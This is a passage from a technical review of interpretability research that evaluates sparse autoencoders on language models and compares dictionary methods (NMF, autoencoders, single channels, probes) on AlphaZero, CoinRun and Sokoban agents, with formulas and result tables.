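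However, the dictionaries were incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were missing most often. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. If this rule held for a Sokoban dictionary with 512 live latents, which is far from certain, a situation would have to occur on about one square in 512, or once every five boards, to have an even chance of getting its own latent. A position that decides the game could easily be rarer than that.

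### Missed cases

Early studies mostly tested whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had more difficulty with the reverse question, how reliably the latent fires when the concept is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without first naming the latent. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked it for 10 new passages of the same kind, and counted how many activated the latent.

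Researchers sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and could test 2,061 of them. Of these, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of those fired on half or fewer of the newly generated passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor generated text did not explain the failures. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate one.

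That puts the failure rate among interpretable latents at only about 6%, lower than the paper's phrase "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity" suggests. But the test excluded nearly four fifths of the sample because those latents either fired too rarely to supply 15 passages or stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages. Sensitivity could be much worse among the excluded latents. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across all seven types of autoencoder that Tian and colleagues compared.

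One known cause of gaps in a latent's activity is feature absorption. If a dictionary has latents for both "mathematics" and "algebra", it can use one fewer active latent by keeping the "mathematics" latent off whenever the "algebra" latent is on. The "mathematics" latent then has unexplained gaps, much like the target latent that turns off when a box covers the target. The model may still represent the broader concept well in both cases.

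### Units that depend on the dictionary

A larger dictionary can split the latents of a smaller one as well as add new ones. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three. One responded more strongly to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest dictionary had one "San Francisco" latent, the middle-sized one had two, and the largest had eleven. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which small dictionaries summarise and large ones approach.

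Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries converge on a canonical set of units. They moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents, while others improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. They then trained a second autoencoder using the atoms of the first as data points. Many atoms turned out to be combinations of more general ones. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Large dictionaries therefore do not arrive at indivisible units. They may store a frequent combination as a single atom because doing so lowers the sparsity penalty.

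Even at a fixed size, the learned dictionary depends on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the seed. On one layer of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained with different seeds shared only about 30% of their latents. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, so the instability depends partly on the method. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a list of the features the model uses.

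Bricken and colleagues did find counterparts, even across two separately trained models, but their dictionary was much smaller and used an L1 penalty. They also looked for the latent with the most similar activations, while Paulo and Belrose compared the learned weights. Two latents can fire on much the same tokens and still have different atoms, so the two findings may be compatible. Similar activations may be enough to support a claim about what an agent represents, but an edit to the agent's activations uses the atom itself.

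### Comparisons with simpler methods

Most early studies compared latents with neurons, which are a weak baseline in a transformer. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) used a stronger baseline, classifiers that read the model's activations directly, and compared them with classifiers that read latents. Both were trained to detect properties of text, using 113 datasets. The paper focused on conditions where a good set of concepts should help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The classifiers that read latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a pool of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. This finding matters more for detecting a property that researchers can already label than for finding properties they don't know to look for, which is the usual reason for training a dictionary.

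*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the learned directions matter. Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder, rather than the model as Bricken and colleagues had done. In one version, they fixed the atoms at random directions and trained only the rest. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's answers. On artificial data with known features, ordinary autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

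A trained encoder can apparently produce latents that look interpretable even when their atoms are arbitrary. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the directions a network uses. The tie could also be partly due to the tests themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing these autoencoders, and found that several could not distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones.

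Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. On the most reliable test, which uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, the scores had a mean of 0.800 and a standard deviation of 0.002. On one setting of another test, which removes latents and measures the damage to a classifier, the mean was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021. At some settings, two of the evaluations gave lower scores as training went on. Chanin also trained four versions of one design that differed in a single setting, each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the versions that could be distinguished from chance, and on at least nine, a different version scored best for each seed.

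Many published improvements to sparse autoencoders are based on differences of this size, measured in a single run. The same caution applies to small differences between dictionaries for an agent, because researchers often train only one agent and one dictionary.

### From activation to intervention

Templeton and colleagues had presented steering as strong evidence that their interpretations were right. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested steering systematically with AxBench, which measures how well a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero. Sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple methods, and asking the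 model to mention the concept worked best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the latents had poor labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, where users tag posts by topic, and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag, using a version of the F1 score adjusted for how common the tag is. They kept the 50 best matches and chose the steering strength for each latent separately, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several of the sites, steering came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. It still fell short of prompting, the simplest baseline, so the claim in the paper's title that autoencoders can outperform "simple baselines" does not apply to prompting.

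Part of the gain may come from easier concepts, since prompting also improved with the new labels. But most of the gap between the two methods in how well they introduced the concept disappeared, which easier concepts alone would not explain. The result shows that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well and that researchers can use labelled data to find them, but it provides little evidence about the average latent.

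In this experiment, it was largely enough for a latent's activity to match a topic well. Jørgensen and Hansen had also filtered the latents by an estimate of their effect on the output, but dropping this filter made only a modest difference. This result fits poorly with *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), which shows that activation data alone generally cannot determine what an intervention will do.

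A simple example illustrates their reasoning. Suppose two coordinates of the activation vector are always equal in natural data, and the output depends only on the second, with a slope of 1. A regression of the output on the first coordinate also gives a slope of 1, which suggests that raising this coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising it alone has no effect. The data contain no case in which the coordinates differ, so no statistic computed from them, whether a correlation or an F1 score, can reveal the mistake. An intervention creates such a case whenever it moves the activations in a direction in which they do not naturally vary. Computing the network's gradient of the output with respect to the activations provides the missing information.

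Guo and colleagues measured the size of the error in four language models on tasks such as naming a country's capital and adding numbers. For latents selected by a statistical method, the effect computed from the gradient was typically 3% to 5% of what a regression on the latent's activity implied. They also removed latents one at a time and checked whether the model's confidence in the answer moved in the predicted direction. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases and the regression in 17% to 35%. The regression scored so low partly because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that fire elsewhere, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

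Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from measuring different things. Jørgensen and Hansen pushed latents hard and checked whether a topic appeared in the text, while Guo and colleagues asked how much, and in which direction, a specific answer would change, so a latent can pass the first test and fail the second. The gradient's predictions failed for most of the latents tested at five times their maximum activation, and several of Anthropic's demonstrations used pushes at least that large.

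The Sokoban agent gave a similar warning, since the probe for the player's next direction predicted moves far better than it could change them.

### Boards as ground truth

The disputes over text persist partly because nobody has a list of the features a language model ought to contain. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen et al., 2024) avoided this problem by using transformers trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. These models receive only a list of moves, but they have to track the board to predict the next legal move. Researchers can compute the board exactly from the same list, which gives them hundreds of checkable features, such as "there is a white knight on f3".

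Their first measure is coverage. For each board feature $g$, they look for the latent $i$ and threshold $t$ that detect it best, and then average over the set $G$ of all features:

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(\phi_{i,t},\, g)$$

Here $\phi_{i,t}$ is 1 when the activation of latent $i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum, and 0 otherwise. A coverage of 1 means every board feature has a latent of its own.

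Board reconstruction tests whether a person could read the position from the latents together. On one set of games, the researchers list the board features that each latent indicates with at least 95% precision. On new games, they mark a feature as present whenever one of its latents fires, then compute the resulting board's F1 score against the real one.

Suppose the knight stands on f3 in 40 positions, and one latent fires on 20 of them while another fires on the other 20, with no false alarms. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 score of 0.67, so the knight contributes only 0.67 to coverage. Reconstruction uses both latents and recovers the knight in all 40 positions. Splitting a feature across latents therefore lowers coverage without harming reconstruction, while a latent that responds to several unrelated pieces harms both.

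The best dictionaries reached a coverage of about half in both games and scored higher on reconstruction, especially in Othello. Dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights scored far lower. Linear probes scored nearly perfectly on the same activations, so the activations contained information that the dictionaries did not isolate. Gradually introducing a penalty closer to the number of active latents during training improved the results.

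This benchmark is the closest language-model counterpart to the convolutional cases, but its scores do not transfer directly. The transformer stores the whole board in one vector, so it needs separate features for a knight on f3 and a knight on g5, while a per-position autoencoder can use a single latent for "knight here". A convolutional agent receives the board as its input, so a latent that detects a knight may only copy that input. Features the agent must compute, such as a planned move, are a better test.

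### The standard for a convolutional policy

A latent in a convolutional policy should be precise over its whole range of activation, since most of the Arabic latent's weak activations were wrong. Sensitivity, or recall, is easier to measure in a game than in text because the simulator can label every square of every board, so researchers don't need to generate test cases. They can also check whether a more specific latent activates where the first one fails to.

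Small edits are more informative than large ones in the causal test because they keep the activations close to values the agent normally produces. To test stability, a researcher who wants to use an atom for edits should check that a retrained dictionary reproduces the atom itself and not only its latent's pattern of activity.

The channel baseline remains the main simple comparison, and the work on language models adds two controls. The first is an autoencoder with random atoms, which shows how much of a score comes from the encoder alone. The second is a dictionary trained on an agent with random weights, which identifies scores that don't depend on anything the agent learned.

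## Matrix factorisation of AlphaZero and CoinRun activations

Two groups used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to fit shared dictionaries to convolutional policies before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came into use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied NMF to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, applied it to an agent for the platform game CoinRun, then edited the network to check their findings. In both cases the factors are the same at every position, like the atoms of a per-position SAE.

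### 36 factors for 256 channels

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search that looks ahead through possible moves. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network. Its input is an 8×8 grid with 119 channels, which hold the last eight board positions and details such as castling rights. The grid then passes through 20 residual blocks. Each block adds the output $g$ of two convolutional layers to its own input and applies a ReLU to the sum:

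$$z^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z^{l-1} + g^{l}(z^{l-1})\big)$$

Every block outputs 256 channels for each of the 64 squares. A ReLU follows every residual addition, so none of these values is negative and NMF applies directly. The ReLU also gives the block outputs a privileged basis, unlike a transformer's residual stream.

To factorise a block, list the squares of a position as the rows of a matrix $Z$ with 256 columns, one for each channel. NMF looks for two smaller matrices with

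$$Z \approx \Omega F, \qquad \Omega \ge 0, \quad F \ge 0 .$$

Each of the $K$ rows of $F$ is a factor, a fixed pattern of 256 channel values. Each row of $\Omega$ holds the $K$ weights that combine these patterns to approximate the activations on one square. McGrath and colleagues chose $K = 36$, so 36 weights replace 256 channel values on each square. They stacked the activations from 10,000 randomly selected positions, which gives 640,000 rows, and minimised the squared error $\lVert Z - \Omega F \rVert^2$. For a new position, one keeps $F$ fixed and solves only for the weights.

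The compression can lose information. For example, suppose there are three channels and two factors, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A square with activations (2, 2, 3) gets the weights 2 and 3 and is reproduced exactly. A square with activations (2, 0, 3) gets at best the weights 1 and 3, which give (1, 1, 3). The difference between the first two channels is lost because the first factor always raises both by the same amount.

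McGrath and colleagues factorised each of the 20 blocks separately and obtained 720 factors in total. Each factor's 64 weights form an 8×8 map of the board. Interpreting the map assumes that, for example, the weight on e4 relates to the pieces on and around e4. The skip connections and the constant 8×8 shape of the layers make this more likely, but McGrath and colleagues point out that the architecture doesn't enforce it.

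### Moves, attackers and unexplained factors

Some factors trace diagonal moves, with separate factors for the player and the opponent. In the first block, they cover moves of at most three squares, and only towards the upper right of the board. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the small reach of a convolution. Each 3×3 convolution passes information one square, and a block has two of them, so computing a bishop's longest move of seven squares takes about four blocks.

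A factor in the third block counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to a square, with a larger weight for more attackers, as one would expect of a linear feature. The network needs this count to evaluate an exchange of pieces, and has to compute it because the input contains the pieces but not the squares they attack. Another factor appears to mark the player's good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

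The evidence for these interpretations is visual. McGrath and colleagues published maps for 50 random positions per factor and report that their interpretations hold in most of them. They add that an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by intervening on the input. A short program could count the attackers of every square in every position, so precision and recall for the third-block factor would have been easy to compute.

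Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues offer three possible reasons: 36 may be the wrong number of factors, grid positions may no longer correspond to board squares, or the factors may represent something too complex to understand without first tracing it through earlier layers. Only the first is specific to their choice of dictionary, so a per-position SAE on the same blocks would have the other two problems as well.

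McGrath and colleagues also computed the covariance between individual activations and the pieces on the board over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. A few first-layer channels at e4 varied with the presence of a bishop or queen, the pieces that can make long diagonal moves, on a particular nearby square. These channels therefore already represent part of what the diagonal-move factors represent. Nobody scored the factors against the channels, so it is unclear whether 36 factors describe a block better than its best individual channels do.

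Channels are easier to follow across blocks than factors. Each block adds to its input, so a channel can keep its meaning through the network. One channel at e4 covaries with opposing central pawns in all 20 blocks, though another's meaning shifts from an opposing bishop in the centre to a pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3 that attacks e4. Factors are numbered afresh in every block, so following one through the network requires matching it by hand.

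Later work on AlphaZero, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), used the search tree as well as the network to find concepts that motivate a sequence of moves. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, proposes repeating the factorisation on Leela Chess Zero.

### Why more factors would not help

Like an SAE, NMF represents the vector at each position as a sum of shared atoms with non-negative coefficients. The main difference is dictionary size. An SAE with an eightfold expansion would have 2,048 atoms for each AlphaZero block, while McGrath and colleagues used 36 NMF factors. If a block stores 300 features in its 256 channels, 36 factors cannot give each feature its own direction, so they have to group features or leave some out. With so few factors, NMF therefore cannot separate features in superposition. It would have the same problem with 200 features on separate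 channels.

Raising $K$ does not solve this. With 256 factors, each NMF factor can be a single channel, so that $F$ is the identity matrix and $\Omega$ equals $Z$. The error is then zero, and any further factors are redundant. An SAE avoids this solution because its sparsity penalty or cap on active latents favours a dictionary that describes each vector with fewer atoms. Plain NMF has no such term, so all 36 weights may be positive on every square.

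Sign constraints also matter, because an SAE atom can raise some channels and lower others, while an NMF factor can only raise them. If only the first of three channels is active at some position, with activations (1, 0, 0), any factor used there that includes the second or third channel adds an error that no other factor can cancel. A ReLU layer produces many zeros, which push the factors towards single channels. When NMF returns factors close to single channels, the method itself may therefore be part of the reason.

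NMF also needs non-negative input. It can be applied directly to activations taken just after a ReLU, but a transformer's residual stream has both positive and negative values, which must first be split into separate parts. The advantage of NMF is that it produces few enough maps to look through. An SAE with 2,048 latents on each of 20 blocks would have produced 40,960 maps per position instead of 720, and McGrath and colleagues already had more than they could interpret.

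### Objects in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward, without touching an obstacle or an enemy. A random seed determines each level, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited.

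Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun for about two billion time steps, after which it failed on roughly one level in 200. The agent sees one 64×64 pixel image at a time and has no memory, so the game shows the player's speed in two small squares in the top left corner. The network has five convolutional layers, then dense layers that output a score for each of nine actions and a value. Only the coin gives a reward, so the value is effectively the probability of finishing the level, discounted slightly for each step the agent takes.

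Hilton and colleagues had designed this network to be easier to interpret. They started from an architecture with 12 convolutional layers, and cutting these to five improved interpretability the most. The detectors for objects in the game were then concentrated in the third convolutional layer, which they call 2b, instead of being spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable features. The findings below all come from this layer, which has 32 channels. It was much harder to find anything interpretable at the other layers.

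The factorisation used a few thousand images sampled from the agent's games. Its matrix had one row for each position in each image and one column for each of the 32 channels. Each factor was named after the image patches where it was strongest. A more common method, which starts from noise and adjusts the image until it activates a unit, produced only featureless clouds of colour for this agent.

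Of the 16 factors, one is labelled "coin", one "buzzsaw obstacle" (a stationary hazard), one "step", and several as ends of platforms, edges of boxes or walls. Four labels join two things with "or", such as "agent or enemy moving right", and two labels occur twice. The labels are based only on the strongest examples, so they may make the factors seem easier to interpret than they are.

The coin factor is polysemantic in a way that language models are not. It responds to coins and also to the speed display, when the square for horizontal speed is white because the player is running right at full speed. The display is always in the top left corner and coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so the factor has only one meaning at each position. The later dense layers have separate weights for each position, so they can process the two meanings differently. A per-position dictionary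 cannot separate them because it ignores position by design. Hilton and colleagues found the second meaning only when they collected the strongest examples for each screen position separately.

### Attribution to the value function

A factor fitted to activations may describe something that the agent detects but does not use. Hilton and colleagues therefore also applied NMF to attributions, which estimate how much each activation contributes to the value. They used a method called integrated gradients. Let $a$ be the activations of layer 2b for some image and $F(a)$ the value that the rest of the network computes from them. The attribution is

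$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The formula scales all activations up from zero to their actual size and averages the gradient along the way. Summed over all positions and channels, the attributions equal $F(a) - F(0)$, so they divide up the whole difference between the value for this image and the value at zero activation.

Averaging the gradient matters when an effect saturates. Suppose that $F$ depends on a single activation, rises with slope 1 until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat, and that the activation is 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so multiplying it by the activation would give an attribution of zero. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in $F$.

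Attributions can be negative, for instance when a hazard lowers the expected chance of success. Hilton and colleagues split them into positive and negative parts and stacked these as separate rows, so that the same factor could represent both. Reducing the attributions to four factors gave "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". These were more relevant to the game than the first four factors fitted to activations.

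Hilton and colleagues used these factors to trace some of the agent's errors. Once, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin factor. Another time, it dropped from 94% to 85% when the agent, crouching in front of a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw factor. They selected these examples by searching for such moments, so the examples illustrate the method but don't measure how often it works.

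Some attributions had the wrong sign. In one image, the buzzsaw factor received positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations in the levels cause these errors. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network can add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with the same result whenever the two appear together.

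### Blinding the agent

To test their labels, Hilton and colleagues removed single factors from the network and recorded what the agent then ran into. Let $v$ be the factor for buzzsaws, a list of 32 numbers. The matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

deletes the component along $v$ from any activation vector and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They multiplied $P$ into the weights of the following layer, which from then on could not read that direction at any position. They made a second edited agent in the same way with the factor for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by the object that caused the failure.

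| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw factor removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy factor removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit caused the failures expected from its label. Removing the buzzsaw factor made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as frequent and left deaths by enemies about the same, while the other edit raised deaths by enemies and left deaths by buzzsaw about the same. General damage to the network would have raised all the columns, so each edit serves as a control for the other. The one side effect, shown in the third row, is that failures caused by enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97. Enemies can change direction, so an enemy that the agent failed to detect while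 it was moving left may be moving right when they collide.

The last row shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, buzzsaws killed the original agent on 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced only about 39% of the possible increase in these deaths. Repeating the edit raised this to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the eight factors in the full analysis missed. In the terms used for language models, the factor is causally relevant but does not capture the whole feature.

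It is less clear that the factorisation was necessary. Hilton and colleagues report that their factors, from both activations and attributions, tended to be close to one-hot, with nearly all the weight on a single channel. Removing a factor was therefore almost the same as removing one channel from the next layer's input. NMF mainly selected the channels worth looking at, and the channel baseline would presumably have scored about as well. The zeros in ReLU activations make NMF more likely to produce near-one-hot factors, so the shape of the factors is weak evidence that the network keeps its features on separate channels. The edits are better evidence, because removing roughly one channel affected one type of object but not the others.

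### The diversity hypothesis

Layer 2b detects objects, and CoinRun levels differ mainly in how their objects are arranged. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorised colour combinations that pick them out. Its rules are few and fixed, and the later layers mixed combinations of objects in ways that Hilton and colleagues could not decipher. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network will usually form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level.

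Their argument for "only if" is that a network trained without varied data can memorise, so it does not need to develop features general enough for a person to recognise. They expect the "if" direction to hold often but not always, because diversity cannot produce a feature that the task does not need.

Hilton and colleagues tested the idea by restricting the number of training levels. An agent trained on only 100 levels had a value that rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorised how many steps remained, and its factors focused on irrelevant background objects. They then trained two agents with each of seven training set sizes. Two researchers, who were not told how many levels each agent had trained on, judged what share of its eight factors was interpretable. The second column of the table averages the published figures over both agents, and the third averages them over both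 agents and both researchers. The last column gives the lowest and highest of the four ratings.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Factors judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
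| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Interpretability and performance on new levels both rise with the number of training levels. But from 100 to 1,000 levels, the agents got better at new levels while their factors became no easier to interpret, and most of the gain in interpretability came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels. The ratings are noisy for agents trained on few levels. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the factors interpretable and the other found 8.75%.

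Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and list two flaws in their ratings. The raters could guess something about the number of levels from how smooth the value curves were, and the rating stopped once the trend seemed clear. The scoring criteria are also a problem because they penalise some monosemantic factors. A factor scored well if it kept to the same objects and its attribution made sense, which meant, among other things, that background objects should not matter. A factor that perfectly tracked one background object would therefore fail. An agent that has memorised its levels will have many such factors, so the score partly measures memorisation, and its link to performance on new levels partly follows from the criteria.

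One of their own results also fits the hypothesis poorly. They retrained the agent with randomly generated images for the game's objects, which made the data more visually diverse, but the method that builds images from noise worked no better than before. They suggest that diversity may matter only relative to what the task requires, since the agent could still rely on simple visual shortcuts. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

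Later work does not seem to have repeated the experiment on another game or with a stricter score. The nearest evidence comes from Filan's *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), which trained convolutional reward models, not policies, to predict the reward in CoinRun from two successive images. They predicted well on held-out data, with a squared error of 0.046 or less, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average. Yet linear probes could not recover the distance between player and coin from the networks with high accuracy, and the networks predicted high rewards for images of random pixels. Varied levels had not been enough to produce the feature a person would expect, which counts against a strong reading of "if". However, fewer than 1% of the examples contained a reward, and a network may have been able to recognise those without measuring any distance.

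*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position and studied only the agent's behaviour. An agent trained on the usual levels, where the coin is always at the far right, typically ran past a coin in the middle and continued to the end of the level. When the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to pursue and collect it wherever it was.

The agent that Hilton and colleagues analysed also runs past a coin that has been moved, although it has a factor for coins with positive attribution to the value function. Part of the explanation is that the value function does not choose the actions. Another part is the correlation behind the unexpected signs. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so attribution on those levels could not show which of the two the agent was pursuing.

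## Autoencoder features and single channels in Sokoban and maze agents

When Hilton and colleagues factorised the CoinRun agent's activations, most of the factors were close to single channels, but their method requires non-negative factors, which favours that result. The atoms of a sparse autoencoder can have negative entries. Taufeeque and colleagues compared autoencoder latents with channels and linear probes, in the most direct test so far of per-position autoencoders on a convolutional policy, and found that everything the autoencoders learned was already in a single channel.

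### The agent and its autoencoders

The agent is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), an architecture that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory that it updates at every step. This version, DRC(3,3), runs its three layers three times before each move.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained the agent for two billion steps on a set of 900,000 levels. The agent gains 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for each step. The trained agent solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set. If it stands still for the first six steps while the network keeps running, it solves another 4.7% of levels. The extra time helps most on levels with long solutions, so the agent seems to work out something like a plan before it moves.

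The search for a good autoencoder covered every combination of the four values of $k$ and three dictionary sizes described earlier with five learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001, for a total of 60 per layer. The dictionaries were relatively large, with 16, 32 or 64 latents per channel, compared with eight per neuron in the 4,096-latent dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on a language model.

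The published scores come from an autoencoder with $k = 8$ on the last layer and cover seven concepts. Three concern objects: the four target squares, the unsolved targets and boxes, and the targets with a box on them. The other four are the directions the agent might move next. A next-move label applies to the whole board, so if the agent is about to move up, all 100 squares are labeled "up".

### Latents against channels

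The table gives precision, recall and F1 score in per cent for each concept.

| Concept | Channel: precision | Channel: recall | Channel: F1 | Latent: precision | Latent: recall | Latent: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Unsolved target or box | 94.9 | 90.8 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 86.6 | 90.7 |
| Solved target | 91.6 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
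| Next move up | 95.7 | ≈ 88 | ≈ 92 | 93.9 | 76.2 | 84.1 |
| Next move down | 98.4 | 80.8 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 79.1 | 87.6 |
| Next move left | 85.5 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 96.1 | 63.2 | 76.2 |
| Next move right | 97.0 | 86.9 | 91.7 | 94.6 | 78.5 | 85.8 |

For the four moves, Taufeeque and colleagues report that the latents' F1 scores were 5.9% lower than the channels' on average. (The approximate values for "up" follow from this average and the other scores.) For the three object concepts, the latents scored the same as the channels or about two points lower. Every latent that the researchers could interpret had a matching channel.

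The latents do worse than the channels almost entirely because their recall is lower. For the four moves, the latents average about 96% precision and 74% recall, compared with about 94% and 85% for the channels. The latent for "left" shows this most clearly, with 96% precision but firing on only 63% of the squares where it should, while the channel covers 85%.

TopK could cause such gaps. It keeps only the eight largest latents on each square of the board, including squares where other latents describe a box or a target. If a latent for the next move ranks ninth, it is set to zero, and no choice of threshold can recover it. Channels are not subject to this limit. Absorption could also cause the gaps, if a more specific latent is active in place of "left" in some situations. Checking which latents are active on the squares that "left" misses could help distinguish the two causes.

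The rows for unsolved and solved targets refer to the same channel, channel 7 in the last layer. High values mark unsolved targets and boxes, and strongly negative values mark solved targets. The autoencoder needs two latents to represent both signs because its activations can't be negative. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the network stored features in opposite directions when they rarely occurred together, and a target can't be solved and unsolved at once. So this channel holds two features in one dimension, which is a mild form of superposition. The autoencoder separated them correctly, but checking the channel's sign does the same.

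The linear probes indicate roughly how much better any dictionary could have done. A probe can combine all 32 channels and, unlike an autoencoder, is trained on the labels. For "down", the probe reached an F1 score of 91.9%, about three points above the single channel. For "left" and "right", it was within half a point of the channel. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mixing channels does not make these features cleaner. An autoencoder that found the best direction for each move could have matched the channels, but would have improved on them only slightly.

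### Whether the test favoured channels

One objection is that people chose the labels, and they tend to think of concepts they have already seen in the channels. The order of the work weakens the simplest form of this objection, because Taufeeque and colleagues looked for interpretable latents first and report that each one was already present in a channel. If they had picked seven good channels first and then searched the dictionary for matches, the comparison would have favored the channels.

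A subtler form of the objection still stands. Visual inspection finds latents that are easy to name, and networks may be most likely to dedicate a channel to those same concepts. A latent that fires on boxes that must wait until another box has moved, for example, would look like scattered noise on most boards, so no one would have named it and it would not be in the table. The dictionary had at least 512 latents, and the seven named concepts are little evidence about the rest.

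The chosen concepts also made the test easy for the channels. The last layer feeds the part of the network that picks the move, so it represents the next move in a convenient form, as expected. Targets are visible in the input image. Features for later pushes, such as "a box will leave this square upwards in 20 steps", would show planning. Taufeeque and colleagues used labels for future moves to train their probes, but the published comparison of latents and channels does not include those labels.

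A second objection is that the autoencoders were too small or badly tuned. The search started at 16 latents per channel, so they were not small, and they may have been too large. Tian and colleagues found that latents in language models become less sensitive as the dictionary grows, and the Sokoban latents' weakness is low recall. A dictionary with two or four latents per channel might have scored better. The selection rule may also have mattered, because the researchers chose autoencoders by explained variance and inspection, neither of which measures recall.

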